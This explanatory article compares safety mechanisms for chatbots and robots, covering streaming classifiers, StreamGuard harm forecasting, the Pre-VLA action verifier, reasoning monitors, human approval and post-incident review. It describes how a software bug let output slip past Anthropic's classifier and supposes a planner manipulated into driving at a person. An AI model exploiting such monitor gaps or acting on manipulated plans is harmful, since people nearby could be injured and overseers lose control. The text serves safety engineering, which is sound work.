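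A stop must also take effect at once. In tests for Anthropic's 2025 paper, one participant seemed to have found a method that defeated the safeguards on every question. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had worked, but an error in the surrounding software had sent users up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. A robot has the same flaw if its arm carries out the rest of a chunk of actions after its monitor raises an alarm.

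False alarms also add up. A command filter that stopped the robot for 0.05% of commands, the rate at which Anthropic's system refuses requests, would interrupt it about three times every two minutes.

#### Forecasting in text and on a robot

StreamGuard comes closest to a robot's safety filter because it predicts harm before it appears. Its developers had language models write several continuations of each unfinished reply, scored how harmful each one was, and trained the guard to predict the average score. The guard can then stop a reply that is still harmless but will probably become harmful.

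A safety filter's value function is also based on predicted futures, but it uses the best possible future instead of the average one. Suppose a robot is driving towards a person and could still stop with a metre to spare, but its VLA usually keeps going. A forecast like StreamGuard's would raise the alarm now because a collision is likely, while the filter would not intervene yet because a safe stop is still possible. Waiting is better if the robot can stop reliably, but the early alarm is better if stopping often fails.

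StreamGuard also tested training on the most harmful continuation instead of the average. On-time stops rose from 92.6 to 95.1%, and false alarms on harmless replies rose from 4.5 to 6.8%. Robot designers face the same tradeoff, but a false alarm that would only deprive a chat user of one answer could make a robot halt suddenly and spill something.

The idea of checking output as it appears also applies to robots, but little of the software can be reused. The robot's version needs sensor data, a fallback, and a forecast long enough for the fallback to work, none of which a chatbot needs in order to stop mid-sentence.

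### Trying again before the arm moves

A robot can replace a rejected action chunk before the arm starts on it, much as a chatbot rewrites a reply. Sun, Guo and colleagues built a system that does this (*Pre-VLA*, 2026).

1. The VLA proposes a chunk of five commands.
2. A second network, the verifier, takes in the instruction, the camera images, the arm's own measurements and the proposed chunk. It estimates the probability that the chunk is acceptable, and separately how much the chunk will help the task.
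3. If the probability is at least 0.275, the arm carries out the chunk.
4. If not, the system adds fresh random noise and the VLA proposes another chunk, up to five in all.
5. If all five fail, the arm carries out the one with the best score for helping the task.

The verifier learned from about 1.18 million chunks that a robot had tried in simulation. Each chunk's label came from an estimate of how well the task would go afterwards. Sun and colleagues lowered the estimate for chunks shortly before a collision or dropped object in a failed run. This trains the verifier to detect the moves that lead to an accident as well as the accident itself.

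On separate test data, the verifier passed 2% of the bad chunks and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. About 5% of the original chunks were bad, so 1,000 chunks would include about 50 bad ones and 950 good ones. The verifier would reject 49 of the bad ones and about 47 of the good ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistakes. A mistaken rejection only delays the robot while another chunk is proposed, but that many mistakes would be intolerable if each one stopped the robot for good.

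Sun and colleagues then ran the system on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks, with 10,000 runs in each of four groups.

| Group of tasks | Success without the check | Success with the check | Average proposals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 72.3% | 81.3% | 1.42 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 39.5% | 45.7% | 2.00 |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.3% | 19.6% | 1.28 |
| LIBERO-Object | 1.1% | 4.0% | 1.37 |
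| Average | 30.8% | 37.6% | 1.52 |

Picking at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain comes from the verifier's choices, not the additional attempts. The underlying vision-language-action (VLA) model was poor at most of these tasks. On six tasks it could already do well, the verifier raised success from 86.5% to 90.7%. Success throughout meant that the robot finished the task, and no people were in the scenes.

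Adding the checks raised the average decision time from 614 to 1,098 ms. The reported figures suggest that the checks themselves account for most of this increase. Each takes 184 ms on average, so at 1.52 proposals per decision they take about 280 of the additional 484 ms. Sun and colleagues instead attribute most of the increase to the additional proposals.

They also consider the result fast enough for real-time control in most cases. At 20 commands a second, five commands last a quarter of a second, so an arm that waited for each decision would move for that long and then stand still for most of a second. The simulator presumably pauses for each decision, so the delay does no harm there.

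A robot holding a real kettle can reject any number of action chunks before it starts to pour. Once the water is running, each new proposal and its check would take more than half a second. Five rounds would take about three seconds, long enough for a half-full mug to overflow. Rejecting a chunk also wouldn't stop the water, because the last command, to pour, would stay in force.

The last step of the method is the weakest as a safeguard. If the check rejects five actions in a row, the robot carries out the most useful of them. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to keep the robot moving, but a robot near people should instead carry out a prepared response, such as righting the kettle. Five rejections may also mean that the robot has no good action left, in which case it needed the check earlier. The method skips the check for the first 20 steps of each run so that it doesn't block the robot's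 preparatory movements.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have a second program read it. This can reveal a harmful purpose before the model acts.

Streaming guards need only milliseconds per token to read a planner's reasoning, but the planner takes longer to write it. At the speeds reported in *Predict, Don't React*, 100 tokens of reasoning take about one second on the faster chat model and ten on the slower. A robot's planner has time for this before the robot picks up a kettle. If an attacker has manipulated the planner into driving at somebody, that plan may well appear in its reasoning before the robot moves.

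There is less written reasoning to check at the levels of a robot's control system closer to the motors. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write short steps in words before it moves, but the fast networks below that level produce no text. The reasoning is also based on the image available when it started, so it won't include a hand that arrives afterwards. And because the words and the motion are separate outputs, an arm can miss the mug even when the written step about filling it is sensible.

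### Asking a person first

Software agents often ask for permission before they delete files or spend money. This works because waiting usually does no harm, and the agent can resume when someone answers. A robot can ask in the same way before it starts, or before a risky phase such as pouring.

People react too slowly to approve anything while a robot is moving. A robot that asks partway through a task must therefore be able to wait safely at that point, and it needs a rule for when nobody answers. For example, a robot heating a pan of oil might ask whether to continue, wait up to two minutes, and turn off the burner if nobody answers, before the oil can catch fire. Software agents seldom need such a deadline, because they can simply treat silence as a no.

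An approval can also become outdated. Someone who approves pouring bases that decision on the kitchen as it is at that moment. If a child walks in before the robot starts pouring, the robot should treat the approval as void and ask again.

### Review after the event

Chat companies also read logs, ban users who abuse the service and retrain the model to fix the weaknesses they find. Sharma and colleagues made this kind of repair after the 128-token error. This works well for text because most bad replies hurt nobody, so the company can learn from thousands of them.

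Robot makers and regulators have equivalents of a chat company's account bans and patches. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the San Francisco crash, and Cruise issued a recall that patched its cars' software. Both measures protected later pedestrians, but neither could help the woman the car had already dragged.

The speed of the review still matters, because every robot with the same software has the same fault. Suppose 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day and a fault injures somebody once in 100,000 hours of work. The fleet will injure about one person every ten days. If the company takes a month to send out a fix after the first injury, about three more people will be hurt. Halting the risky task on all the robots on the day of the first injury would prevent those later injuries.

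Some harms happen slowly enough that a review can still help the person affected, as when a robot leaves the wrong pill in a dish or throws a ring in the bin. A daily review of medicines handled and objects thrown away would take little effort, but a maker that sees reviews only as a way to improve the next version could easily overlook it.

Bans and patches also need care on a machine that may be moving. When a company cuts off an abusive user's account, a chatbot can just stop answering, but a robot carrying a pan has to put it down first.

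### Robot methods proposed for chatbots

Researchers have also applied ideas from robotics to text. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that most text safeguards judge one reply at a time, although some conversations go wrong gradually. A user may show several small signs of being at risk, none alarming by itself, and a support chatbot may never recommend professional help. Roboticists have long dealt with sequences of acceptable steps that lead to an unacceptable result.

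The Grounded Observer puts a second model beside the chatbot to follow the whole conversation and check each proposed reply against rules that a developer can change without retraining either model. If a reply breaks the rules, the observer can block it, have the chatbot write another or steer the conversation elsewhere. Researchers used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools.

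Pandya and colleagues likewise want guardrails for software agents to define failure by its consequences. For a shopping assistant, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below a month's living costs, regardless of what the agent wrote.

These proposals borrow from robotics the practice of looking several steps ahead and having a recovery ready. Fast reactions matter less, since a chatbot can usually take another second. The mathematical guarantees don't carry over. Ramnauth and colleagues say their system offers no absolute guarantee, because it can only estimate the state of a conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. A braking robot's filter can work with a distance in metres, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a conversation is to doing harm.
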